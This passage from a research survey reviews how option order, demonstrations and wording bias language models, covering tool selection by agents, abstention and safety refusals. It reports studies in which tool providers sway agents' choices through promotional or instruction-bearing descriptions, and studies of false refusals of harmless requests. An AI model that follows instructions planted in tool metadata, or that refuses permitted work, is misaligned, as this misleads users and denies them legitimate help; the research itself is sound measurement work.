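Teng and colleagues instead isolated the options from one another. In Prism-1, the model processes the question once, then scores each option without access to the others, using the log-odds of "yes" against "no". After training, accuracy was 78.0% with Qwen and 79.5% with Gemma, within a point of the ordinary prompt. When a question counts as correct only if the answer is right both before and after a shuffle, Prism-1 outperforms the ordinary prompt by 3.7 points with Qwen and 1.6 with Gemma.

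Isolating the options has drawbacks. Prism-1 scored about four points lower than the ordinary prompt on a set of tasks that the training did not cover, and it is poorly suited to questions with answers such as "none of the above", which depend on the other options. It also does not remove the effect of demonstration order, because the model would still read any demonstrations from left to right, in the shared text before the options.

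Commercial services don't yet offer the same guarantee. Teng and colleagues tested two decision models released in September 2026, Jev 1.13 and Mercury Decide. Shuffling the options once changed 4.7% of Jev's answers and 7.6% of Mercury's, while repeating the question without shuffling changed 1.3% and 0.7%.

### Comparing the remedies on one model

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen3-8B, using tasks such as rating reviews and detecting hateful tweets. They measured how many answers flipped when they reversed the numbering of the labels. Without a remedy, accuracy averaged 55.6%, and 12.7% of answers flipped. The table shows changes in percentage points. The first four rows cover five tasks, and the last three rows cover only the three tasks with more than two labels.

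| Remedy | Accuracy | Label-order flips |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | −2.9 | +3.3 |
| PriDe | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Averaging two label orders | −1.1 | not measured |
| Averaging two demonstration orders | −0.4 | not measured |
| Comparing the query with one demonstration at a time | −8.9 | +27.8 |
| Inserting the query into a sorted list | −27.6 | +2.1 |
| Finding the closest labelled example in a list | −0.7 | −18.1 |

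Contextual calibration increased flips on average, but inconsistently. The standard deviation of its effect was 4.6 points, larger than the average increase. Averaging has no flip rate because it merges the answers from both orders into one.

PriDe's poor result may come from how Wang and colleagues adapted it. The original method requires every answer to appear in every slot, but Wang and colleagues used only the normal and reversed numbering. On a five-point scale, 3 means "neutral" in both. The estimated preference for 3 therefore includes how often the model classifies reviews as neutral, and dividing by it removes some of the signal. A fairer test would rotate the meanings through all five numbers, though the scrambled scales might cause other errors.

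The most successful remedy, which Wang and colleagues call listwise-compare, divides the demonstrations into five groups with one example of each label. The model picks the example in each group that is closest in sentiment to the query, and the most common label among its picks becomes the answer. Before this remedy, 12.7% of answers flipped on average over five tasks, so the average for any three of them can't have been more than about 21%. The reduction of 18.1 points on three tasks therefore left a flip rate of at most about 3%.

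It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the comparison itself, because each answer combines five votes and voting alone makes answers more stable. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with five votes from an ordinary prompt. Testing both numberings also takes ten runs per query.

Reducing one kind of flip can increase another. Wang and colleagues also tried combining the one-at-a-time comparisons by subtracting the query's losses from its wins. Flips from reordering the demonstrations fell by 41 points for one sorting direction and 33 for the other, but flips from reversing the labels rose by 24.5 points. Accuracy was almost the same as without a remedy. With 25 demonstrations, the method takes 50 runs per query.

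These results show that contextual calibration and PriDe can fail, but not that they usually do. The study used one model with 8 billion parameters, 200 test texts per task and labels that mostly form a scale from bad to good. Reversing such a scale changes more than position, because a model may have learned that 5 usually means good. Wang and colleagues did not measure flips from reordering the demonstrations for the first two remedies.

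Their results also show that a fix for one model can make others worse. Combining prompt settings that had each reduced label-order flips on Qwen3-8B lowered its flip rate from 12.7% to 11.7%. The same combination raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6% on Gemma 3 12B and from 13.6% to 17.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Anyone choosing a remedy should therefore test it on the model, task and kind of reordering they expect in use.

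## Tool choice in assistants

For each request, the model in an assistant with tools decides whether to call a tool and, if so, which one. Choosing a tool resembles classification with the tool names as labels, except that the prompt describes every label. Worked examples, the order of the tools and the wording of the prompt could each bias both decisions. These influences need separate tests, because a strong effect of order or wording is not evidence that examples also have an effect.

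A model's only information about a tool is usually the text of its name, description and schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. The tool's provider normally writes all three, and the model can't check them before choosing a tool.

### Usage examples

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends including usage examples in a tool's description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested whether an example makes a model more likely to choose the tool. They gave the model a request and two copies of the one tool that could handle it, and added a usage example to one copy's description. They ran each of the 258 requests twice, swapping the order of the two copies, so that position favoured neither.

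GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy with the example in 47.3% of cases and the plain copy in 41.9%. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 46.7% and 29.3%. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because a model could call both copies or get the call wrong. On a larger set of 658 requests, the averages over ten models were 53.2% and 31.5%, and GPT-4.1's gap grew to about ten points.

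The examples did not make the tool calls more accurate. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 80.4% of cases when one had an example and in 81.0% when neither did. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 76.0% and 76.7%. The preference therefore had no benefit here, though favouring well-documented tools could be sensible where the tools themselves differ.

Part of the effect may come from length, since an example makes a description longer. When Faghih and colleagues lengthened one copy's description without adding an example, GPT-4.1 preferred it by 49.4% to 37.4%, a wider margin than the example had produced. Length can't explain Qwen2.5's preference, because it chose the two copies almost equally often when one description was longer (38.2% to 38.0%).

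This experiment resembles the extreme case of majority label bias, in which only one label has a demonstration. But a usage example shows how to call a tool, while a classification demonstration shows which label an input belongs to. The results are also totals over all requests, so they don't show whether the example shifted the model's preference by the same amount on each request, as an offset would.

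Examples can also help a model use a tool it has already chosen. Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, gave a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters between zero and five examples, along with the tool's documentation. Average success over four kinds of task rose from 27.0% with no examples to 35.0% with one and 47.0% with five. Nearly all the gain came from API calls (2% to 38%) and database queries (26% to 64%). Success on web navigation and command-line tasks rose by only 2 and 4 points, or one and two tasks out of 50.

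When Kumar replaced two of the five examples with malformed ones, success on interface calls fell from 38% to 14%, but success on database queries fell only from 64% to 56%. The interface-call test required an exact format, so the examples probably helped there mostly by showing that format, as Min and colleagues found for classification. These figures measure task completion, and a model can complete more tasks without changing which tool it prefers.

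An experiment closer to the classification ones would put complete exchanges in the prompt, some where the assistant calls a tool and some where it replies in plain text. Varying the proportion of the two types while keeping the final request fixed would test for majority label bias, and reordering the exchanges would test for recency bias. Usage examples and task success are not substitutes for these tests.

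### Two tools with nothing to choose between

The effect of list order is much better documented. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. These figures understate its preference for the first tool. It used at least one correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it used both in 80.2 + 13.6 − 81.0 = 12.8% and the second alone in only 0.8%. Qwen2.5 used the first tool in 76.7% of cases and never used the second.

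These shares don't show how strong the preference for the first place is. Two identical tools have the same signal, so if a model always takes the more probable option, a bonus of 0.01 in log-odds for the first tool decides every case, just as a bonus of 5 would. Measuring the bonus requires cases where the second tool has the stronger signal.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, call exactly one of two tools at temperature 0. When the listings were identical, both models chose the first tool about 86% of the time. Wang then added empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", to the second tool's listing. With four kinds of praise combined, nano chose that tool 98% of the time and mini 82%, so the praise outweighed the advantage of being listed first.

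Order mattered most when the listings gave the model no reason to prefer one tool over another, which is the pattern an offset would produce. For nano, the gap was 72 points with identical listings and 47 with equivalent listings in slightly different words. It was zero when one tool did not cover the region or language the request needed.

Another of Wang's results doesn't fit a fixed offset, because the direction of the bias changed with the tool descriptions. When praise appeared alongside a numeric limit too small for the task, such as an email tool that reaches three recipients when the request has 120, nano's preference reversed, and it chose whichever tool came second about 85% of the time. The direction also differs between models. In an exploratory comparison with two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 chose the first tool in at least 80% of trials, but Claude Sonnet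 4.6 chose it in 21%.

The order of the tool list can affect a model's internal state before it writes the first word of its call. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal state at the end of the prompt over two or three requests for each tool. They then predicted the model's choice for a new request by finding the closest average. Among requests where shuffling the tool list changed the choice, the prediction for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. In Qwen and Llama models of similar size, the prediction did not reliably distinguish the two.

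### Real tools that do the same job

Identical tools are rare, but many providers sell similar ones. For *BIASBUSTERS* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services from an online marketplace, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five services could satisfy. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

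They measured how far the choices were from an even split:

bias = ½ × Σ |share of option i − 1/5|

If one service gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even. Bias is calculated separately for services and for positions in the list. A model that always calls the same service scores 0.8 for service bias and 0 for position bias, because rotating the list puts that service in every position equally often. A model that always calls the first tool scores 0 for service bias and 0.8 for position bias.

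| Model | Bias between services | Bias between places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each of those rigid habits gives an average of 0.4 over the two measures, and GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek come close at 0.38. In groups of services where a model strongly preferred one, position mattered little, and in groups where it had no favourite, position usually decided the choice. This result with real tools matches the pattern in Wang's experiment.

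The services had different descriptions, and a model may reasonably choose the one that best matches the request, so an uneven split between services isn't necessarily a mistake. Blankenstein and colleagues looked for causes and found that similarity between the request and the description best predicted how often a model chose a service, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Together, the seven features they measured, including length and promotional words, explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

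Blankenstein and colleagues also scrambled parts of the listings. For Gemini, replacing the descriptions and the explanations of inputs with random text moved 45% of the calls to other services, while changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. Scrambling made the choices less even. They conclude that models partly rely on hidden preferences. However, random text isn't neutral either, since some strings may attract a model more than others.

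Training can directly create a preference for a tool. When Qwen3-8B was trained further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection service, that service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with most of the increase in the first third of the training. This preference resembles common token bias, and rearranging the prompt can't remove it.

One way to even out the choices is to have a smaller model list the tools that can handle the request, then pick one of them at random. With Qwen3-14B as the smaller model, bias between services fell from 0.34 to 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, and bias between places fell from 0.42 to 0.08. Qwen3-14B almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable.

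This method discards all of the main model's preferences instead of estimating an offset, so it also loses any sound reason to prefer one suitable tool. That makes sense for a marketplace that wants to treat providers fairly, but less sense for a user if one service is faster or more accurate. Shuffling the list takes less computation and gives every tool the same chance of coming first, but each choice still depends on the order, and the model's preference for one service remains.

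### Wording and the choice of tool

The wording of a tool's description affects which tool a model chooses far more than usage examples do. Faghih and colleagues took two copies of a tool and added a sentence to the description of one, calling it the most effective tool for the purpose and instructing the model to use it whenever possible. On average over ten models, the edited copy was used correctly in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. When they added a usage example instead, the figures were 53.2% and 31.5%. Part of the added sentence is an instruction, so a model that follows it isn't simply biased.

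The praise in Wang's experiment contained no instructions and no checkable facts. It raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini, but it never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the required region or language. When the tool's only flaw was a number too small for the task, praise raised nano's choices of it from 16% to 51%. Praise again seems to act as a bonus that decides close cases, if small models find it harder to compare a number with a request than to notice a missing region.

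The layout of the listing changed how much the praise mattered. With the limits in running text next to praise for the weaker tool, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time. Putting the limits in separate fields raised this to 75% with the praise still there, and removing the sales text as well raised it to 88%. Without praise, nano chose the capable tool 84% of the time even with running text, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. The fields alone did not improve mini's choices.

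### Whether to call at all

In the experiments so far, the model had a suitable tool and mostly chose among versions of it. The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open models (8 to 30 billion parameters) the same questions under five wordings of the instruction. In one of the five subjects, the models answered multiple-choice questions about molecules and could call a program that computes the answer.

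One question asks how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule contains. Qwen3-8B called the program under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong, although the program would have returned the same number as before.

To measure how much of a change in accuracy comes from calling, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski start from an identity. Let c be the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then

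accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose that, across all wordings combined, a model calls a tool on 75% of questions and is right 98% of the time when it does and 45% when it doesn't. Its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.53 = 84.8%. Under one wording, it calls the tool on only 55% of questions and is right 98% of the time with it and 41% without it. Its accuracy is then 0.41 + 0.55 × 0.57 = 72.4%, a drop of 12.4 points.

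Calling less often accounts for 11.0 points, which is the change in c multiplied by the average of the two accuracy gaps, 0.20 × (0.53 + 0.57) / 2. The remaining 1.4 points come from lower accuracy on questions without a call. This split doesn't prove that more calls would have fixed the errors, since the questions a model answers without a call may be harder or easier than the others.

On the molecule questions, models that called the program were right at least 97% of the time, so accuracy closely followed the frequency of calls. This strongly affected comparisons between models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski define the spread of a pair of models as the range of their accuracy difference over the five wordings. The median spread with tools was 0.17, which is the spread if one model leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another. The median was 0.02 when the prompt already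 contained the program's answer and models didn't need to call the program.

Near-perfect scores alone don't explain the small spread. Replacing about a quarter of the supplied answers with wrong ones lowered accuracy by up to 26 points, but the spreads were still no wider than when the models answered directly without any tool information. The models read the program's answer in much the same way under every wording, but the wording affected whether they requested it.

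On molecule questions, about 94% of the variation in the accuracy differences between models was associated with changes in how often they called tools. The figure was 75% for questions about networks, but under 10% for financial tables and mathematics, where tools returned only intermediate values. On those tasks, models can choose different tools, give them different inputs and use the results differently without changing the number of calls.

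Asking for only the answer caused some of the missed tool calls. With that wording, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters called tools on at most 3% of questions, compared with at least 61% with the other wordings. "Only the answer" could reasonably mean that tool calls are ruled out, so this is partly a misunderstanding of the instruction. However, removing the phrase made little difference for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and the wordings that led to fewer calls were barely consistent across the six models.

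The interface also affected how often models called the program. In the main experiment, models wrote their calls as lines of plain text. When three of them used their built-in format for tool calls instead, they called the program on essentially every molecule question, whatever the wording. A second description of the tools had almost the same effect on the three models that received it. These changes removed the detected instability on molecules but not on every subject. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on the financial tables still ranged from 28% to 90% with the built-in format.

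### One verb that switches the call on or off

A single verb can change whether a model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and a tool for writing files. On 300 tasks, the model always called the tool when the task began with an action verb such as "write", never when it began with an analysis verb such as "discuss", and 86.7% of the time when it began with a neutral verb such as "handle".

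The effect depends on whether the verb fits the tool. When requests used the verb "review", the model called the file-writing tool on only 4% of them, but it called a tool for submitting reviews on all of them. The model responded to what the user wanted and what the tool could do, so most of the verb's effect is signal, in the terms used for classification.

The offset comes from the instructions on how to write a tool call. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured the average probability that the reply would open with a call:

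| Parts of the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool schema and format instructions | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Role and format instructions | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format instructions only | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Role and tool schema | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The model almost never started a tool call without the format instructions. Given only those instructions and a request, it nearly always started one, whatever the request's verb, like a classifier that predicts the same label for every input. Adding the tool schema made the decision depend on the request.

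Converting these average probabilities into log-odds gives a gap of roughly 7.3 between neutral and analysis verbs with the full prompt, but only about 3.4 without the schema. The schema therefore did more than shift the log-odds by a constant, which would have left the gap unchanged. Replacing the schema with unrelated text of the same length did not restore the gap, so the schema's content must have made the model more sensitive to the verb.

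Gong and colleagues then located the decision inside the model, using 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb and led to opposite decisions. At layer 24 of 36, copying the internal state at the end of the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a call in every test pair. They averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs to get one fixed vector. Adding it to the analysis prompts made the model call every time, and subtracting it from the action prompts stopped every call.

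The vector also worked outside these prompts, though less reliably. In long customer-service conversations with at least 16 tools, adding it led to a call on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5%. Similar vectors controlled calls in six other models.

Analysis verbs seem to suppress a tool call that the format instructions have already made likely. Gong and colleagues identified five internal features that were more active after analysis verbs and opposed the vector. When they switched these features off and left the wording unchanged, tool calls on analysis requests rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. None of the prompts contained demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether demonstrations would act on the same internal state.

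### Could a content-free request measure the offset?

Contextual calibration would use an empty request to estimate the assistant's bias towards calling a tool. Gong and colleagues measured this bias, but to study the default rather than to correct it. An empty message, a greeting and an unrelated question never led to a call when the full instructions were included, and the highest probability of a call was about 0.05% (log-odds of −7.6).

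Treating that figure as the offset would be a serious mistake, because subtracting −7.6 adds 7.6 to the log-odds of a tool call for every request. Analysis requests had an average call probability of 0.8%, or log-odds of about −4.8. The correction would raise this to +2.8, a probability of 94%, so the assistant would usually write a file when the user asked to discuss one.

The correction fails because an empty message has a right answer, which is to call no tool. Similarly, a pair of unrelated strings has a right answer in an entailment task. A neutral verb is no better as a reference point, since "handle this function" may well be a request to write the function.

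For the choice between tools, two identical listings come closer to a neutral reference. Because their content is the same, any difference in their probabilities comes from their positions in the list or their names, and swapping the names separates the two effects. The method requires each tool's probability, because counting answers at temperature 0 shows only which position the model favors. Even with those probabilities, an estimate from identical listings would have had the wrong sign in Wang's test with praise and a small numeric limit.

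Labelled requests are a safer basis for calibrating the decision to call a tool. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can collect some requests that need a tool and some that don't, then choose the threshold that best separates them. The measurements on Qwen3-8B suggest that the developer would have to repeat this whenever the tools or the format instructions change.

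## Refusing and declining to answer

An assistant can leave a question unanswered because it lacks the information or because it judges the request harmful. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of missing information, in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Declining to give a dose is abstention, whereas a model that won't explain how to commit identity theft is refusing for safety reasons and may know the answer.

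Bias has to be measured differently for abstaining and refusing. A model should abstain when the question has no answer or when it would have answered incorrectly, whereas it should refuse a harmful request however well it could have answered. Researchers often call both "refusal", and the Refusal Index, despite its name, measures abstention.

### Demonstrations that say "UNANSWERED"

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on five datasets of factual questions. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of abstaining and its probability of being wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

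A single run shows whether a model abstained on a question, but not how likely it was to abstain, so the method estimates the index from two passes. In the first pass, the model can answer or return the word "UNANSWERED". The second pass repeats the questions it declined, with a prompt that requires an answer. This sorts the questions into four groups, according to whether the model abstained and whether its answer was wrong. The method then fits a statistical model with two hidden scores for each question, one for the tendency to abstain and one for difficulty. The statistical model assumes that the language model abstains when a question's abstention score passes a threshold. The index comes from the correlation between the two scores.

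The first-pass prompt had four versions, designed to vary how often models abstained. Each had ten demonstrations, of which typically 0, 1, 4 or 6 had the answer "UNANSWERED", depending on the version. The instruction also varied, and in the version with six it told the model to be very cautious. The same question could have different answers in different prompts. For example, a question about the year Baleka Mbete became South Africa's deputy president has the answer "2008" in the second-pass prompt and "UNANSWERED" in the most cautious first-pass version.

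The table shows how much the results changed across four prompts for five models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. "Change" is the result under the prompt with the most abstention minus the result under the prompt with the least, divided by the average over all four. For example, an abstention rate that rose from 20% to 60%, with an average of 40%, would have a change of +1.00. "Variation" is the standard deviation divided by the average.

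| Model | Abstention rate: change | Index: change | Abstention rate: variation | Index: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | +0.93 | +0.06 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-35B | +0.95 | −0.19 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.43 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.54 | +0.14 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.04 | +0.42 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Average | +0.98 | +0.07 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The average change of +0.07 makes the index look steadier than it was, because rises and falls cancel out. The average absolute change is 0.18. The variation figures avoid this problem, and they still show the index varying only about a quarter as much as the abstention rate.

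Gemma-3-12B is the exception. Its index changed by 42% of its average, but its abstention rate also changed more than twice as much as any other model's. Its index is also poorly measured. Pan and colleagues report a value of 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.19. These figures must contain an error, because the interval excludes the estimate.

The results for the other four models match what a shift in the offset would produce. Suppose three questions of increasing difficulty have log-odds of abstaining of −3, −1 and +1. The probabilities of abstaining are then 5%, 27% and 73%, averaging 35%. If a more cautious prompt adds 2 to each of the log-odds, the probabilities become 27%, 73% and 95%, averaging 65%. The model abstains nearly twice as often, but the order of the questions doesn't change, so neither does the rank correlation with difficulty.

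The models declined more questions under the cautious prompts, but the stable index suggests that their discrimination, meaning their ability to pick out the questions they would get wrong, stayed mostly unchanged. The index doesn't prove that the shift was equal for every question, because any change that keeps the ranking would also leave it stable. On average, accuracy on the questions the models answered rose by 49% of its mean, but the share of all questions they answered correctly fell by 80% of its mean.

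Comparing models also shows that the abstention rate does not determine the index. GPT-4.1 abstained on 6% of the SimpleQA questions and GLM-4.5 on 79%, but their indexes were almost the same, at 0.28 and 0.30. Two Claude models had the highest index, 0.52.

This design does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations. The instruction changed along with the share of "UNANSWERED" labels, so it could have caused all of the difference in results. The instructions are also hard to rank by strictness. The version with no "UNANSWERED" labels tells the model to answer only if it is confident, while the version with four allows reasonable guesses. A test of the demonstrations would keep the instruction fixed and change only the labels.

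Even if the labels did cause a shift, it might not be an error. If ten demonstrations were a fair sample, the add-one rule would estimate the rate of "UNANSWERED" at 1/12 when none have that label and 7/12 when six do, a difference of about 2.7 in log-odds. Hand-picked demonstrations aren't a fair sample, but they can still show how cautious the prompt writer wants the model to be.

Documents in the prompt may affect discrimination as well as the offset. Across five models, the average index was 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts, 0.24 on a mixture in which half the questions came with contradictory documents, and 0.32 on a mixture in which half came with documents that lacked the answer. The questions also differed, so the documents may not account for the whole drop.

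### Offering "Unknown" as an option

Listing abstention as an option can make a model abstain more. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (July 2025, since updated with newer models), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems, half true and half false. When the models could answer only "true" or "false", their average accuracy was about 79%. When "Unknown" was added, they chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

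Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models could have answered these problems. That is only partly true, because a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The averages also imply an accuracy of roughly 86% on the remaining problems, so the models abstained more on harder problems, but too readily.

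The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so they could distinguish those problems from the others. This suggests that part of the error is a constant offset in the label scores. Ling and colleagues did not test a fixed correction to those scores, but one helped Qwen3.5-9B when it answered "unknown" to nearly every logic problem.

Replacing "Unknown" with a synonym or an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But a third option next to "True" and "False" could reasonably mean "neither", and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

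Moving "Unknown" to another place in the list also had little effect, changing how often the models chose it by at most 4.1 percentage points. The type of question mattered much more. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, the models chose an added "Unknown" only 0.2 to 7.4% of the time, so an offset estimated on true/false questions would be far too large for four-answer questions.

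Instructions can also make models abstain more. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing situations in which a model should not give a definite answer, models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, with no significant fall in precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). A shift in the offset could explain this if few answerable questions were close to the threshold. But the prompt also described what makes a question unanswerable, which could have helped the models distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Additional training for reasoning had the opposite effect in two models, reducing abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average.

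### What a refusal rate includes

Measuring safety refusals is harder, partly because other parts of a service besides the model can decline a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a provider's input classifier, the model's written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the input classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. If these were reported as a single refusal rate of 23.6%, most of it would come from the classifier.

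The effect of demonstrations described here applies only to the model's own refusals. A separate classifier that labels requests "safe" or "unsafe" can have its own offset, as the tests of those label words showed.

Counting refusals by their opening words is also unreliable. This method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but judges who considered the whole reply put it at only 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the method undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% when the judges found 11.5%. A refusal score calculated by adding up the probabilities of common openings has the same problem.

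### Refusals and the number of demonstrations

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about the law in mainland China and Hong Kong. The questions are generally harmless, such as what to do about a bill for goods you never ordered. The prompts contained zero to five demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations had no consistent effect on refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far less often with two demonstrations than with one. Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, refused more often with demonstrations than without. The refusal rates of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B stayed about the same. These differences suggest that the demonstrations didn't simply teach models to favour answering, since that should have reduced refusals in all of them.

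Cao and colleagues suggest that Claude's additional answers were wrong, because its accuracy did not rise by a comparable amount. But it did rise, from 78.1% with one demonstration to 81.5% with two. They also describe Vicuna-7B's accuracy as stable, though it fell from 45.1% without demonstrations to 37.8% with five. Vicuna-7B's additional refusals may therefore reflect a general difficulty with longer prompts rather than greater caution.

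Refusals were rare. Without demonstrations, Vicuna-7B refused more often than any other model, but it still refused only 721 questions (2.9%). The count includes any reply that declined to choose an option, so it mixes safety refusals with abstentions and is weak evidence about either.

### Personas and wording

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of harmless requests, known as false refusals. They gave 16 open models three classification tasks and asked how a person from a particular group, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would label each text. They tested 15 personas and nine prompt wordings. The average refusal rate was 1.4% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness.

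Adding a persona made some models refuse far more often. On the offensiveness task, it raised the refusal rate by 17.3 percentage points for Qwen1.5-32B, which almost never refused without a persona, and by 13.2 points for Gemma2-9B. Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.3% for a man across models and tasks.

Some of these refusals may be reasonable objections to speaking for a whole group. The count also included replies that began with phrases such as "it's impossible", so it did not cleanly separate refusal from abstention.

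The wording of the prompt affected refusals less overall than the model, the task or the persona, but it could have a large effect on individual models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of offensiveness requests when the prompt left the form of the answer open. Its average over three answer formats was 17.3%, so nearly all of its refusals must have come from that one format. The same is true of Gemma2-9B, which refused 39.7% of requests in the open format and 13.2% on average.

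Two Llama 2 models seem to have responded in the opposite way. They refused 60.9% and 74.3% of requests in the open format, compared with averages of 76.5% and 87.4% across all formats. Opposite effects like these can cancel out when researchers pool the models, which makes wording look less important than it is for each model.

Newer models often refused less. On the offensiveness task, Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never refused, though the Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. These results show that a prompt can affect refusals even when the text to be classified stays the same, but none of them comes from changing demonstrations.

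### Testing for an offset in refusals

Neither SafeLawBench nor the persona study can show whether demonstrations shift refusals by an offset. Testing this would require the same kind of experiment as for tool calls. The prompts would contain earlier exchanges in which the assistant either helps or refuses, and researchers would change only the share of refusals and measure the effect on harmless and harmful requests.

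Suppose a model refuses one harmless request 2% of the time and one harmful request 90% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of −3.9 and 2.2. If demonstrations bias the model towards refusing by adding 1 to both log-odds, the probabilities rise to 5% and 96%. If the demonstrations raised only the probability of refusing the harmful request, they would have made the model better at distinguishing the two requests.

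Demonstrations can also make models refuse harmful requests less often, so a fall in false refusals may come from a general loss of caution. Testing only harmless requests can't show whether this has happened. Testing only harmful requests isn't enough either, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

The choice of test set also matters, because a shift towards complying would barely show on a set where models already refuse very little. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports unanimous model-written refusals for a group of recent models on only 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, refusal rates were 15.2 to 45.2%.

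### What would a neutral baseline for refusal be?

Contextual calibration would give refusing and complying equal scores on an empty request. As with tool calls, this is the wrong target, because an empty request gives the model no reason to refuse. If a model refused an empty request with 1% probability, the correction would raise its probability of refusing a harmless question from 0.5% to 33%.

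Batch calibration would be no better. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so subtracting the average log-odds of refusal could make the model refuse about half of all requests, most of them harmless.

A truly neutral input would be a request for which refusing and complying are equally good. Finding one requires judging how harmful it is to refuse wrongly and to comply wrongly, so the developer has to set the threshold based on those harms. A developer could reasonably set different thresholds for the same request in a public chatbot and in a tool for trained security researchers.

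Abstention has a clearer reference point because a developer can check whether an answer is correct. The developer can make the model answer every question in a labelled set, as in the second pass of the Refusal Index, and measure how often it is right at each probability of abstaining. The developer must still decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

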